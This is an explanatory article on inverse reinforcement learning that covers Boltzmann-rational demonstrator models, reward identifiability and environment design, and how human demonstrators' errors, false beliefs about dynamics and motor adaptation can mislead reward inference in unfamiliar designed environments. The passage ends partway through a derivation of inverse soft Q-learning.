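# Human demonstrator error in unfamiliar environments designed for reward learning

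## How a reward function is learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. A person, the demonstrator, carries out a task while a program, the learner, records each move. The learner then searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, under which those moves make sense. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested using IRL to learn a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

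Demonstrations take people's time, so some researchers collect them in a designed environment, which they pick or build so that people with different goals would behave differently in it. Such an environment is often new to the demonstrator, who may misjudge what their actions do, plan badly or fumble the controls. A learning algorithm that treats these mistakes as deliberate choices can infer the wrong reward.

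### States, actions and values

In a simple example, a person stands in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with a tea machine on square 1, at the left end, and a coffee machine on square 5, at the right end. Each square is a state, and "left" and "right" are the actions. The dynamics are the rules that determine what happens after each action. Here, each action moves the person one square, and reaching a machine ends the task. The person likes both drinks but prefers tea, so the reward function assigns 8 to the step that reaches the tea, 4 to the step that reaches the coffee, and 0 to every other step. Together, the states, actions, dynamics and reward function form a Markov decision process. Researchers call a simple one laid out in squares a grid world.

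Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5, which is steep but keeps the numbers round. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the reward it earns at once plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

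Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. From the middle square, going left earns nothing now and 8 one step later, so its value is 4. Going right leads to the coffee and has a value of 2. Stepping right and then turning back for the tea would be worth only 1. The two actions' values differ by 2.

### From an action to a belief about rewards

A person who always took the best action would walk to the tea every time. People are less regular than that, so the learner needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would act. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality:

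$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a'))}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks better actions. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the best action approaches one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the usual justifications for the formula. One is that it gives the most random behaviour compatible with certain constraints implied by the observed behaviour. Another treats deliberation as using energy, so that a person stops before finding the best option. The paper also argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models.

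Much of the theory uses a variant of this model in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The choice rule has the same exponential form but uses slightly different values. Economists derived this rule separately by assuming that private random shocks affect each decision. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

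Now the learner can run the model in reverse. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R \mid s,a) = \frac{P(R)\,P(a \mid s,R)}{\sum_{R'} P(R')\,P(a \mid s,R')}$$

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses at even odds. Either the person prefers tea, with the rewards above, or the person prefers coffee, with the 8 and the 4 swapped. Let $\beta$ be 1. The person steps left from the middle. A tea-lover does this with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^2)$, about 0.88, and a coffee-lover with probability about 0.12. Belief in the tea hypothesis therefore moves to

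$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

One step raises the learner's belief from 50% to 88%. The next step, from square 2 to the tea, raises it only to 89%, because even a coffee-lover standing next to the tea would probably take it. How much an action reveals depends on where the person is when they take it, which is why the environment matters.

Evidence from several environments combines by multiplication. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

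$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(\tau_i \mid R, T_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the path the person took in environment $i$ and $T_i$ is that environment's dynamics. The learner scores each path under the dynamics in which the person produced it. The formula takes for granted that the person knew those dynamics too.

### Why one environment can leave the reward open

More data from the same corridor will not always identify a person's reward function. For example, the tea-lover's reward function could be changed so that stepping right from the middle gives a reward of $-1$ and any step from square 4 gives an extra 2. This describes a person with different tastes, who dislikes heading for square 4 and enjoys leaving it. But the value of going right from the middle is $-1 + 0.5 \times (4+2)$, which is still 2. Both actions at square 4 gain the same amount, so the choice there doesn't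 change either. The two reward functions therefore predict identical behaviour on every square, for every value of $\beta$.

Suppose someone now builds a wall between squares 3 and 4, so that a step to the right leaves the person in place. Under the original reward, that step wastes time and has a value of 2. The altered reward also subtracts 1 for the step, and the person never receives the later bonus that would have offset it.

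| Environment and reward | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of going left ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor, original reward | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Open corridor, altered reward | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Walled corridor, original reward | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Walled corridor, altered reward | 4 | 1 | 95% |

The wall has made the two hypotheses distinguishable, although telling 88% from 95% with any confidence would take several dozen choices.

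The question of whether behaviour pins down the reward is called identifiability, and the trick with square 4 is an instance of a general recipe. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state. Pay it out whenever the person acts in that state, and charge the discounted expected amount for the state they go to next:

$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

As Kang shows, this raises the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the choice probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences between the actions' values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a demonstrator with the randomness bonus this family contains every reward that fits. They also point out that with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ entries, while the choice probabilities supply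 only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because they must sum to one in each state. That leaves one free number per state, even if the learner knows exactly how the person behaves.

A simpler kind of ambiguity comes from places the person never goes. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate it with a maze that has three goal squares and some lava to avoid. The expert walks to the nearest goal, so watching the same maze repeatedly would never reveal the other two. With three successive mazes, chosen to expose what was still unknown, their method located all the goals and most of the lava. Layouts with the same kinds of square can still differ in how much they reveal about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two such grid worlds. Lessons in one were enough to recover a reward that worked in both, while lessons in the other left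 an ambiguity that could cause failures in the first.

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can in principle be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which makes no difference to behaviour in a task that never ends. The person must pursue the same reward in both, and the two must differ sufficiently in their dynamics or in the discount factor. Roughly, a disguise like the one at square 4 has to leave behaviour unchanged in both environments, and in a suitable pair only a constant does. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a check on the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics. Two versions of a 100-square grid world passed the check although they differed only in the chance that a move went to a random neighbouring square, which was 40%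 in one and 20% in the other. The experts' behaviour in the two versions was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments will identify the reward completely if some part of the state, such as the wind, changes regardless of what the person does. A learner may still recover enough of the reward to act well. In their windy grid world, four experts facing different wind patterns supplied enough information to train a good policy for new patterns.

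Real learners also see a finite number of demonstrations, so environments that barely differ are of little use to them. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a world with two states in which the expert wants to be in the second. In both environments where the expert is observed, actions barely affect where the expert ends up. The rank check passes, but the opposite of the true reward fits both experts nearly perfectly, and it fails badly in a third environment where actions do matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how much two sets of dynamics differ, not just whether they differ.

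*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent work to measure the benefit. Each method received 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the learned rewards were tested under 1,000 sets of dynamics that the learner had not seen. When the ten training environments differed from one another by about the same amount, learning from a single one gave a worst-case loss of 0.18. Rotating through all ten reduced the loss to 0.03, and selecting environments strategically improved on rotation only slightly. Selection helped more when the environments differed by uneven amounts, with losses of 0.24 for a single environment, 0.20 for rotation and 0.13 for the best selection method. All the demonstrations came from simulated experts, who followed the assumed choice rule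 exactly in every environment, however unusual it was.

### When the demonstrator model is wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two basic difficulties in learning a reward from behaviour. Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, and the model that connects rewards to behaviour will in practice be wrong. The second difficulty is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define it by treating a demonstrator model as a function from rewards to ways of behaving. The person behaves according to some function $g$, and the learner assumes a function $f$. The learner sees the behaviour $g(R^*)$ that the true reward $R^*$ produces and infers a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. If $f$ and $g$ differ, the model is misspecified,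 and $\hat R$ may be some distance from $R^*$.

Ordinary human error can cause the mismatch. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) mention short-sightedness and excessive optimism among the known biases. They also note that a robotic arm can infer the wrong goal when the person operating it isn't used to its controls or the way it moves.

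Whether more data helps depends on the kind of error. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model human investors, separates random mistakes from behaviour that deviates systematically from the best choice. In the corridor, a coffee-lover with $\beta = 1$ makes random mistakes, stepping the wrong way from the middle about 12% of the time. A typical record of ten trips therefore has nine first steps to the right and one to the left. Each step to the right multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by $e^2$, and the step to the left divides them by the same factor. The final odds are $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million to one, in favour of the correct answer.

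Now suppose the same coffee-lover wrongly believes the machines have swapped places. Suppose also that the recording stops before the cup fills, so it doesn't show the mistake. The typical record is now nine steps to the left and one to the right. The learner, which has the machines' true locations, infers odds of nearly nine million to one that the person prefers tea. Ten more trips with the same split would square those odds.

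Random error averages out in this way only if the learner has the right model of the noise. In the Boltzmann formula $\beta$ always appears multiplied by the values, so a learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 2 for a person whose real $\beta$ is 1 will settle on rewards half their true size, and further data will not correct the scale. (Estimating $\beta$ is a problem of its own.)

The formula also treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, given the state and the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people are consistent, whether from habit, fixed biases or limited computation. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days running, although route B is better. If the reward is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats the first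 four days as unrelated mistakes. In IRL the reward is unknown, so the update explains the pattern by assigning a higher reward to route A, which the commuter may not prefer. Each further morning on route A makes that inference appear better supported.

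## Why environments chosen to reveal a reward are often unfamiliar

A learner that picks environments for what they reveal about the reward may put a person somewhere they have never been, unlike the commuter with three routes, who knew the roads. Whether this happens depends on the rule the learner uses to pick environments.

### Picking the environment where the best guess does worst

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method around a loop:

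1. Sample reward functions from the current belief.
2. Find the environment in which the best compromise between those rewards has the greatest expected regret.
3. Observe the expert there.
4. Update the belief and start again, until the budget for demonstrations runs out.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is the value it gives up compared with acting optimally. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment with dynamics $T$, under reward $R$, the regret is

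$$\ell_R(T,\pi) = V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}$$

where $V^*$ is the value of optimal behaviour from the start and $V^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$. The learner doesn't know $R$, so it averages the regret over its belief $P$ and solves

$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\left[\ell_R(T,\pi)\right]$$

The inner step finds the compromise, which is the optimal policy for the average of the sampled rewards. The outer step finds the environment where even this compromise falls furthest short.

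If a person in the corridor is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, the average reward function gives 6 to each machine. The compromise is to walk to either one. If it is the tea machine, a tea-lover loses nothing, but a coffee-lover gets a value of 2 instead of a possible 4. The table compares this corridor with three altered versions.

| Environment | Regret if the person prefers tea | Regret if the person prefers coffee | Expected regret |
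|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor of five squares | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Wall in front of the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls on both sides of the person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three squares, with a machine on each side of the person | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The rule picks the three-square corridor. With $\beta = 1$, a person there chooses their favourite drink 98% of the time, so one step moves the learner's belief from 50% to 98%. In the original corridor, the belief reached only 88%.

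Regret also shows when to stop collecting demonstrations. If the maximum regret is zero, the average reward already leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment, even if the exact reward remains unknown. The rule therefore uses no demonstrations to learn about squares that no sensible route would cross, whereas a rule that simply reduced uncertainty might.

### Results in mazes and simulated robots

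ED-BIRL, the version for small grid worlds, samples rewards by Bayesian IRL. It chose the three-goal mazes described earlier, with two demonstrations in each. Randomly placed obstacles worked poorly by comparison, and some trapped the expert. In a second version of the task, the best route in each random maze led to the same goal, and extending the run to eight mazes still did not reveal all three goals.

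ED-AIRL handles larger problems, where sampling from an exact belief would take too much computation. It fits a separate reward function to the demonstrations from each environment and treats these functions as equally likely hypotheses. It also fits one joint reward function to all the demonstrations. It then chooses the next environment to be the one where a policy trained on the joint reward does worst, as measured by the separate reward functions.

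Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and on simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Every method received 50 demonstrations from simulated experts. ED-AIRL spread them over five environments (ten for the maze) from a set of 20. One comparison method drew its environments at random from the same set, and another used only the standard environment. A third, GAIL, imitated the expert in the standard environment without estimating a transferable reward. The scores below come from ten new environments per task and are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

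| Task | ED-AIRL | Random environments | Standard environment only | Imitation (GAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 17 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −6 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 110 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 75 |

Careful selection helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random selection did as well as careful selection, so the gain over a single environment came from variety. Imitation easily outperformed reward learning in Swimmer, where changes to gravity and the body hardly affected the copied behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which simply copies the expert's actions, scored even higher there, at 130. In Ant, all three reward-learning methods did worse than acting at random, and the algorithm they were built on was already known to perform poorly on that robot.

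### Earlier theory and later methods

The idea of choosing tasks to identify a reward is older. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split a person's reward into a lasting part, such as courtesy towards pedestrians, and a task-specific part, such as getting the car parked. The learner knows the task-specific part and can change it. They proved that the learner can then recover the lasting part to within $\epsilon$ after a number of demonstrations that grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

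The proof uses a simple world where, in each state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying, and the person's choice shows whether the value they place on the state, plus that bonus or penalty, is above zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values. If the values lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each one to a range about 0.002 wide. Each demonstration covers the person's choices in every state, so the same ten are enough for all states.

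Later methods use different kinds of human input. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one environment and queries a Boltzmann-rational expert for actions in states where the learner's own policy may be poor. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses full trajectories in synthetic grid worlds, selected by expected information gain. *CRED* (2026) also designs environments, but it generates two paths through each one and the person chooses between them, so the person doesn't have to act in the environment.

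Villin and colleagues revisit demonstrations in chosen environments, using a learner that first cycles through all the available environments. It then picks the one that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, a variant that skipped the cycling phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simply cycling through the mazes did with 100.

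### Four sources of unfamiliarity

These methods measure how new an environment is to the learner. How unfamiliar it is to the person depends on how little they have practised pursuing this goal, in this place, with these controls. An environment can therefore be new to one but not the other. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues count a different car, location or time of day as a new environment, but most drivers would cope with any of those.

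A design method most directly changes an environment's layout and dynamics. It might add a wall to a maze, or alter the friction of an object that a robot has to move. Appearance can matter even when the rules stay the same. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), players did worse when random textures filled the empty space in a game and made that space look like the ladders and platforms.

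The task may also be new. Someone can know a kitchen well but never have cooked the dish a researcher assigns. In the proof by Amin and colleagues, the place stays the same and only the payoffs change, so only the task is new.

The controls are a separate difficulty, because a person may know exactly what they want a robot arm to do but be unable to make it do that. Villin and colleagues note that each demonstration on a robot requires a skilled human operator.

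Finally, few people have demonstrated a task to a program that uses their actions to infer what they want and to choose their next environment. They may start acting for the program's benefit, which the Bayesian update does not account for because it assumes that each demonstration depends only on the reward and the dynamics.

### The argument, premise by premise

We should expect more human error in designed environments if three premises hold: telling reward hypotheses apart requires situations where they imply different actions, such situations seldom arise in everyday life, and people act less well where they lack practice. The demonstrations that reveal the most about the reward would then also tend to contain the most mistakes.

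An environment can separate two hypotheses about the reward only if they predict different behavior there. This is almost true by definition, as the altered reward in the open corridor showed. Consistent with this, Villin and colleagues found that choosing among the available environments gave no advantage when they all revealed the same information about the reward.

The conflict doesn't have to be hard for the person, though. In the three-square corridor, the person has no route to plan, yet the learner gets a nearly decisive answer. The stay-or-leave choice is just as simple. So this premise alone is no reason to expect unfamiliar environments.

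There is reason to expect difficult choices when the learner needs a precise estimate. In the guessing game, the learner keeps adjusting the charge towards the point where the person is indifferent between staying and leaving. By the tenth demonstration, the two options differ in value by at most 0.002, so a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ picks each with probability close to 1/2, and a single wrong answer permanently excludes the true value.

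Consumer research has found a similar problem in people. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 choice experiments covering two product categories. Respondents answered less consistently as the designs became statistically more efficient. They did not have to learn a new environment, so some of the error in informative designs may be unrelated to unfamiliarity.

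**Everyday situations seldom create conflict between possible rewards.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training AI agents. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that tolerates an error of that size may never correct this behaviour.

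A learner watching a person in the same mazes would have to wait about 1,000 trips for one that distinguished the two goals, whereas a designer could build that maze immediately. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that such mazes are rare, so their result doesn't establish how rare conflicts are in ordinary life. When a shop runs out of a favourite product or a road closes, even people who know their surroundings well have to make choices that reveal their preferences. The Hopper and HalfCheetah results also suggest that unplanned variety is sometimes enough.

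How much this premise matters depends on what the learner has to do later. Amin and colleagues also studied a setting where the tasks come from the outside world, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner's proposed behaviour is significantly worse than their own. They showed that the number of these corrections is at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values and $\epsilon$ is the loss the person will tolerate. If similar tasks keep recurring, the learner discovers little more about the reward, but it rarely needs to. Designed environments become valuable when the learner must act in places where nobody has shown it what to do.

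**People act less well without practice.** This premise has the most exceptions. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed video games to be unlike existing ones and gave players no instructions or stated goal. People solved every game, though the designers had helped them by including an easy first level, turn-based play and a few simple controls.

According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper about AI players of these games, ten people tried each game for the first time, and the organisers kept it if at least two finished every level. A game could therefore count as "solved" even if eight of the ten didn't finish it.

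Success can also require a lot of learning during play. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the same games. The 144 successful runs averaged about 950 actions. Players correctly recognised a rule before it first took effect in only 4% of the cases where the timing of both could be compared. They later corrected 11 of the 15 false conclusions about rules that the researchers identified, but a dataset of successful runs probably overstates how well people recover from mistakes.

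Many of those actions were not attempts to win. Liu and colleagues found that players also acted to gather information, and point out that repeatedly pushing an object could be an experiment, part of a solution or the result of a false belief. An IRL program that receives only the actions would treat all of them as the pursuit of reward. A maze is much simpler than one of these games, but two demonstrations per maze leave a demonstrator much less time to learn.

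The selection rule may limit how much practice a person gets in each environment. An environment usually has less to reveal once a person has demonstrated in it, so the learner moves on just as the person is getting used to it. In all five runs on the continuous maze, ED-AIRL avoided mazes similar to the one it had started with. But when Villin and colleagues had their method choose 100 times among ten unevenly varied environments, it favoured five that resembled the rest in what they revealed, along with the most isolated one, so a person would have returned to those six many times.

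Villin and colleagues offer a guarantee for experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective, or who act more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, and no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error. The guarantee holds only if a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Someone who acts well in familiar environments and badly in unfamiliar ones will generally not meet that condition.

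### What an optimal planner can solve

Kleine Buening and colleagues remark that the environments their rule selects are generally solvable for the expert. An environment scores highly only if someone who knew the reward could do much better than the compromise. In the corridor with walls on both sides, nobody can reach a drink, so every policy does equally well and the regret is zero.

The formula assumes an optimal planner. $V^*$ is the value of the best possible behaviour, and it is no lower when a person would be unlikely to find the route. A maze with a long, winding path to an unknown goal can therefore score well even though most people would get lost in it. Discounting happens to reduce this problem somewhat, because it tends to favour short routes. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the three-goal maze, a reward 40 steps away counts for about 4% as much as one 10 steps away.

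Selection by information gain lacks even this safeguard. Villin and colleagues report that their method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Their simulated expert moves at random in such a maze if the layout is otherwise open, which reveals that no reachable square is better than another. A person would probably behave differently, and might walk towards a goal, search along the wall for a gap and eventually stop. A learner that assumes random movement would wrongly infer from the search that the person prefers the squares beside the wall.

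One remedy is to replace the optimal planner with a model of how people really move. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, did this for a related problem, altering a grid so that an observer can tell early which of two goals someone is heading for. They first had 200 online workers navigate random grids of 36 squares. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of the moves made by workers held out for testing, while a neural network trained on the other workers' moves predicted 84%. (Some of the first model's misses may have been equally short routes.)

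They then redesigned 30 grids and tested them on another 200 workers. Grids designed with the human model produced less overlap between the routes to the two goals than grids designed for an optimal planner, and made people's goals easier to infer. Only the layout was new to these workers. They could see the whole grid, knew their goal and moved one square at a time.

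## Demonstrators who misjudge what their actions do

In Kasumba and colleagues' grids, workers knew that each move would take them one square in the direction they chose, but a person steering an unfamiliar robot has to guess what moving the controls will do. If they guess wrong, they can plan carefully and act consistently and still work against their own goal.

A demonstrator's internal dynamics model is what they believe about the effects of their actions. Call it $\hat T$, to separate it from the real dynamics $T$. Someone who plans well with a false model chooses according to the values

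$$\hat Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

This is the earlier formula for the value of an action, with the person's beliefs in place of the real probabilities. The environment still responds according to $T$, so the person may end up somewhere they didn't expect. A standard IRL program assumes that $\hat T$ and $T$ are the same.

The coffee-lover who thought the drinks machines had swapped places had a false internal model, which is why their mistakes didn't average out as noise does. A poor planner, by contrast, knows what each step does but loses track over a long route, and does better when the route is short. Someone with a false internal model goes wrong even one step from the machine, and would give the wrong answer if asked where that step leads. But the two problems can be hard to tell apart from actions alone. Reddy, Dragan and Levine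 (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people who know the real dynamics perfectly may still plan with a simplified version, because the full one takes too much thought. Their actions would then look like those of someone with false beliefs.

### A near tile and a far tile

Suppose a player in a game can walk to a near tile, worth 1, or jump to a far tile, worth 1.5. The walk always succeeds. The jump succeeds half the time, and a miss earns nothing, so its expected value is 0.75. But the player believes it succeeds nine times in ten, which would make its expected value 1.35, so they jump.

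A learner that uses the true odds values the jump at $0.5w$, where $w$ is the unknown worth of the far tile. A player who always took the better option would jump only if $0.5w$ were greater than 1, so the learner infers that the far tile is worth more than 2. Every further jump seems to confirm this.

Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the player jumps 59% of the time, because they believe jumping is worth 0.35 more than not jumping. The learner solves $0.5w - 1 = 0.35$ and gets $w = 2.7$. This is the true worth multiplied by the believed chance of success and divided by the real chance, or $1.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5$. The result is the same for any $\beta$ above zero, provided the learner knows $\beta$. A more consistent player makes the mistake more often, jumping 97% of the time when $\beta = 10$.

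The learner's error matters once a robot acts on the inferred reward. With $w$ at 2.7, the robot would jump on the player's behalf whenever the chance of success was above 37%, but a player who knew the odds would want it to jump only above 67%. Underconfidence makes the learner undervalue the far tile instead. If the jump succeeded 90% of the time and the player believed it succeeded 50% of the time, the learner would infer a value of 0.83 for the far tile and conclude that the player preferred the near one.

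Demonstrators may overrate a jump because of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over outcomes that depend on chance. People also misjudge dynamics unrelated to their own abilities.

### Beliefs about how objects move

In 1981 Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green showed college students diagrams of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw its path if the cord were cut. Donley and Ashcraft (1992) report in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* that 75% of the students drew the wrong path. Reddy and colleagues cite the 1981 study as evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

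Drawing a path differs from acting, however. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave 32 students the same problem in three forms. In one, the students moved a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was cut. In another, they chose when to cut the cord to land the ball in a fixed bucket. The screen hid the ball's fall and then showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. Finally, the students drew the paths on paper.

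When they were catching or releasing the ball, 24 of the 32 students behaved most like a model that used the correct laws of motion, with some uncertainty about how far away the pendulum was and where the ball was going. Only 7 drew roughly correct paths. The drawings varied so much that no single pattern accounted for more than 22% of the students. A learner therefore couldn't replace Newton's laws with one set of popular misconceptions. It also couldn't rely on a questionnaire, since what people draw may be a poor guide to the beliefs behind their actions.

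The students still made systematic errors. They usually placed the bucket too close to the centre of the screen when catching, and often overshot the bucket when releasing. The model with correct physics made similar errors because of its uncertainty about the scene. Someone can understand the rules of an environment and still misjudge a particular action's effect in a consistent direction.

False beliefs about motion sometimes affect actions as well as drawings. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people tried to drop a ball onto a target on the floor while walking in a straight line. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell. A learner that assumed these people had accurate beliefs would infer that they were aiming for a spot beyond the target.

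Showing people how things move may correct some of these beliefs. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at recognising the correct path of a ball leaving a curved tube when they saw the ball moving. But the review also reports that about half the people who watched videos of an object dropped by a moving carrier thought it fell straight down. Donley and Ashcraft found that college physics courses significantly improved students' answers, but the gains varied considerably with the problem and the group of students. Two people may therefore come to the same new environment with different internal models.

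### How quickly people adapt

People also revise their internal models as they act. In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (1994), Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi asked eight people to hold the handle of a robot arm and move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. The robot then pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's speed and direction. At first the force drove people off course, and their hands hooked back towards the target. Over the course of 1,000 reaches, all eight returned to nearly straight paths.

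The researchers switched the force off without warning on some of these reaches. Participants' hands then veered in roughly the opposite direction, and the error grew as they practiced with the force. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi concluded that the nervous system had built a model of the force and was compensating for it in advance. The participants didn't seem aware that they were adapting.

These after-effects are a problem for a learner that keeps changing the environment. A demonstrator who has just got used to one robot may apply beliefs suited to it to the next. Their mistakes would then depend on the order of the environments, which the Bayesian update does not account for.

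How long adaptation takes depends on the task and on what researchers measure. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* reproduces data from people reaching for a single target. A new sideways force initially pushed them 25 to 30 mm off course, and the error fell to nearly zero within about 25 reaches. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi used targets in eight directions and compared the whole path of the hand, which may be why their participants were still improving after hundreds of reaches.

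People can keep learning after they start reaching the target. *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning* found that people changed their planned movement early on and stopped changing it once failures became less common. Their actual movements kept changing for longer, which the study attributes to slower learning of the internal model. A researcher who starts recording as soon as a demonstrator succeeds could therefore start too early.

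*Individual Differences in Sensorimotor Adaptation Are Conserved Over Time* reports that healthy people adapt faster when they meet the same force again, even weeks later. A learner that returns to earlier environments instead of always picking new ones would benefit from the demonstrator's practice.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to designed environments. First, classical models predict that paths after the force is removed should nearly mirror the paths when it first appeared, but *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* found that the movements of 22 participants did not fit this prediction. Updating a single model of the force may therefore not fully explain what people learn. Second, most experiments make a modest change to a skill people already have. Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo (2026), in *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves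 asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition*, note that researchers know less about how people learn entirely new relationships between movements and outcomes. A very strange environment might require that kind of learning, and the 25 attempts in the force experiment would then be a poor guide to how much practice people need.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

A learner can correct for false beliefs if it first observes the person pursuing a known goal. In the tile game, a researcher could temporarily make the far tile worth exactly 2. A player with $\beta = 1$ who still believes the jump succeeds nine times in ten would jump 69% of the time. From this rate and the two known rewards, the learner can infer that the player believes the jump has a 90% chance of success. It can then apply that estimate to the original game, where the player jumps 59% of the time,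 and correctly infer that the far tile is worth 1.5.

Reddy and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this in larger environments, called inverse soft Q-learning. They assume that the person follows the exponential choice rule with $\beta = 1$ and the bonus for random action. For each training task $i$, with known reward $R_i$, the person's values must satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q_i(s,a)$$

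The $V_i$ term is a smoothed version of the maximum in the ordinary formula, which is why these are called soft Q-values. The person has different values for each task but the same beliefs $\hat T$ in all of them.

The learner can't find $\hat T$ by recording where each action led, because that would give it the real dynamics. Instead it searches for beliefs and values together, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

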